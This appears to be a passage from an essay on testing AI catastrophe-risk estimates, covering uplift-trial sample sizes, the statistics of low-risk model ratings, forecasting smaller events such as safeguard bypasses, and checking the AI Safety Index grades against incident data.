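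A trial with volunteer teams, like the uplift studies that Murray and colleagues recommend, could check part of it. The necessary size depends on the question:

- To show reliably that a model raises success from 25% to 30%, as the experts estimated at the low end for models of late 2024, a trial would need about 1,250 teams with the model and 1,250 without.
- For a rise from 25% to 40%, it would need about 150 of each.
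- To find out which of the pilot's two groups was closer, about 20 teams with a model that can solve the hardest puzzle would usually be enough, because group A's answers imply about 14 successes and group B's about eight.

The small trial addresses the belief on which the two groups disagree, and it costs less than one percent as much as the largest trial. It would not settle how well criminals do, since the volunteers are not criminals.

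### Low-risk ratings and grades

Developers often rate the risk of a catastrophe from a new model as low or very low. If no catastrophe follows, that only weakly supports the rating. If a company released 20 models with such a rating and none caused a catastrophe, the record would still be compatible with a risk of up to 14% per model at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the risk is below 1% per model, the company would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe. That calculation also assumes that the models are similar, which they are not.

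A company can make its low-risk ratings easier to check by also forecasting smaller events that would be more likely if the ratings were wrong. For example, if it rates a model as unlikely to help hackers, it could estimate the chance that outside researchers will get past the safeguards within three months and the number of confirmed attacks the model will contribute to within a year. These events happen often enough for readers to score the forecasts. If the forecasts are consistently too low, readers have a reason to doubt the company's low estimate of the risk of catastrophe as well.

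The AI Safety Index grades developers but makes no prediction, so a test would have to assume that better practices lead to fewer incidents and then count the pairs of companies that fit. Counting incidents would probably make the best-graded companies look bad. They have the most capable models and the most users, and they earn credit for reporting what goes wrong, while a company that hides its incidents would appear safe. OpenAI received a C, the second-best grade in the index's summer 2026 edition, which used evidence up to 3 June. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), growth in the company's safety research picked up after its response to the "Hugging Face incident" that July, but one incident at one company can't confirm or refute the grade.

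A fairer test would count incidents that come to light without the company's help, such as through court cases, police reports and findings by outside researchers, and divide the total by the number of users or the amount of work the models do. It would also compare companies whose models have similar abilities. With nine companies in the index and two editions a year, such a test would take several years to detect anything but a very strong relationship. The Future of Life Institute could get results sooner by asking its reviewers, when they grade, to estimate the chance that each company will have a serious incident of a defined kind within 12 months. Those estimates could then be checked against what happened, as the 272 experts' probabilities of catastrophe can be in 2030.
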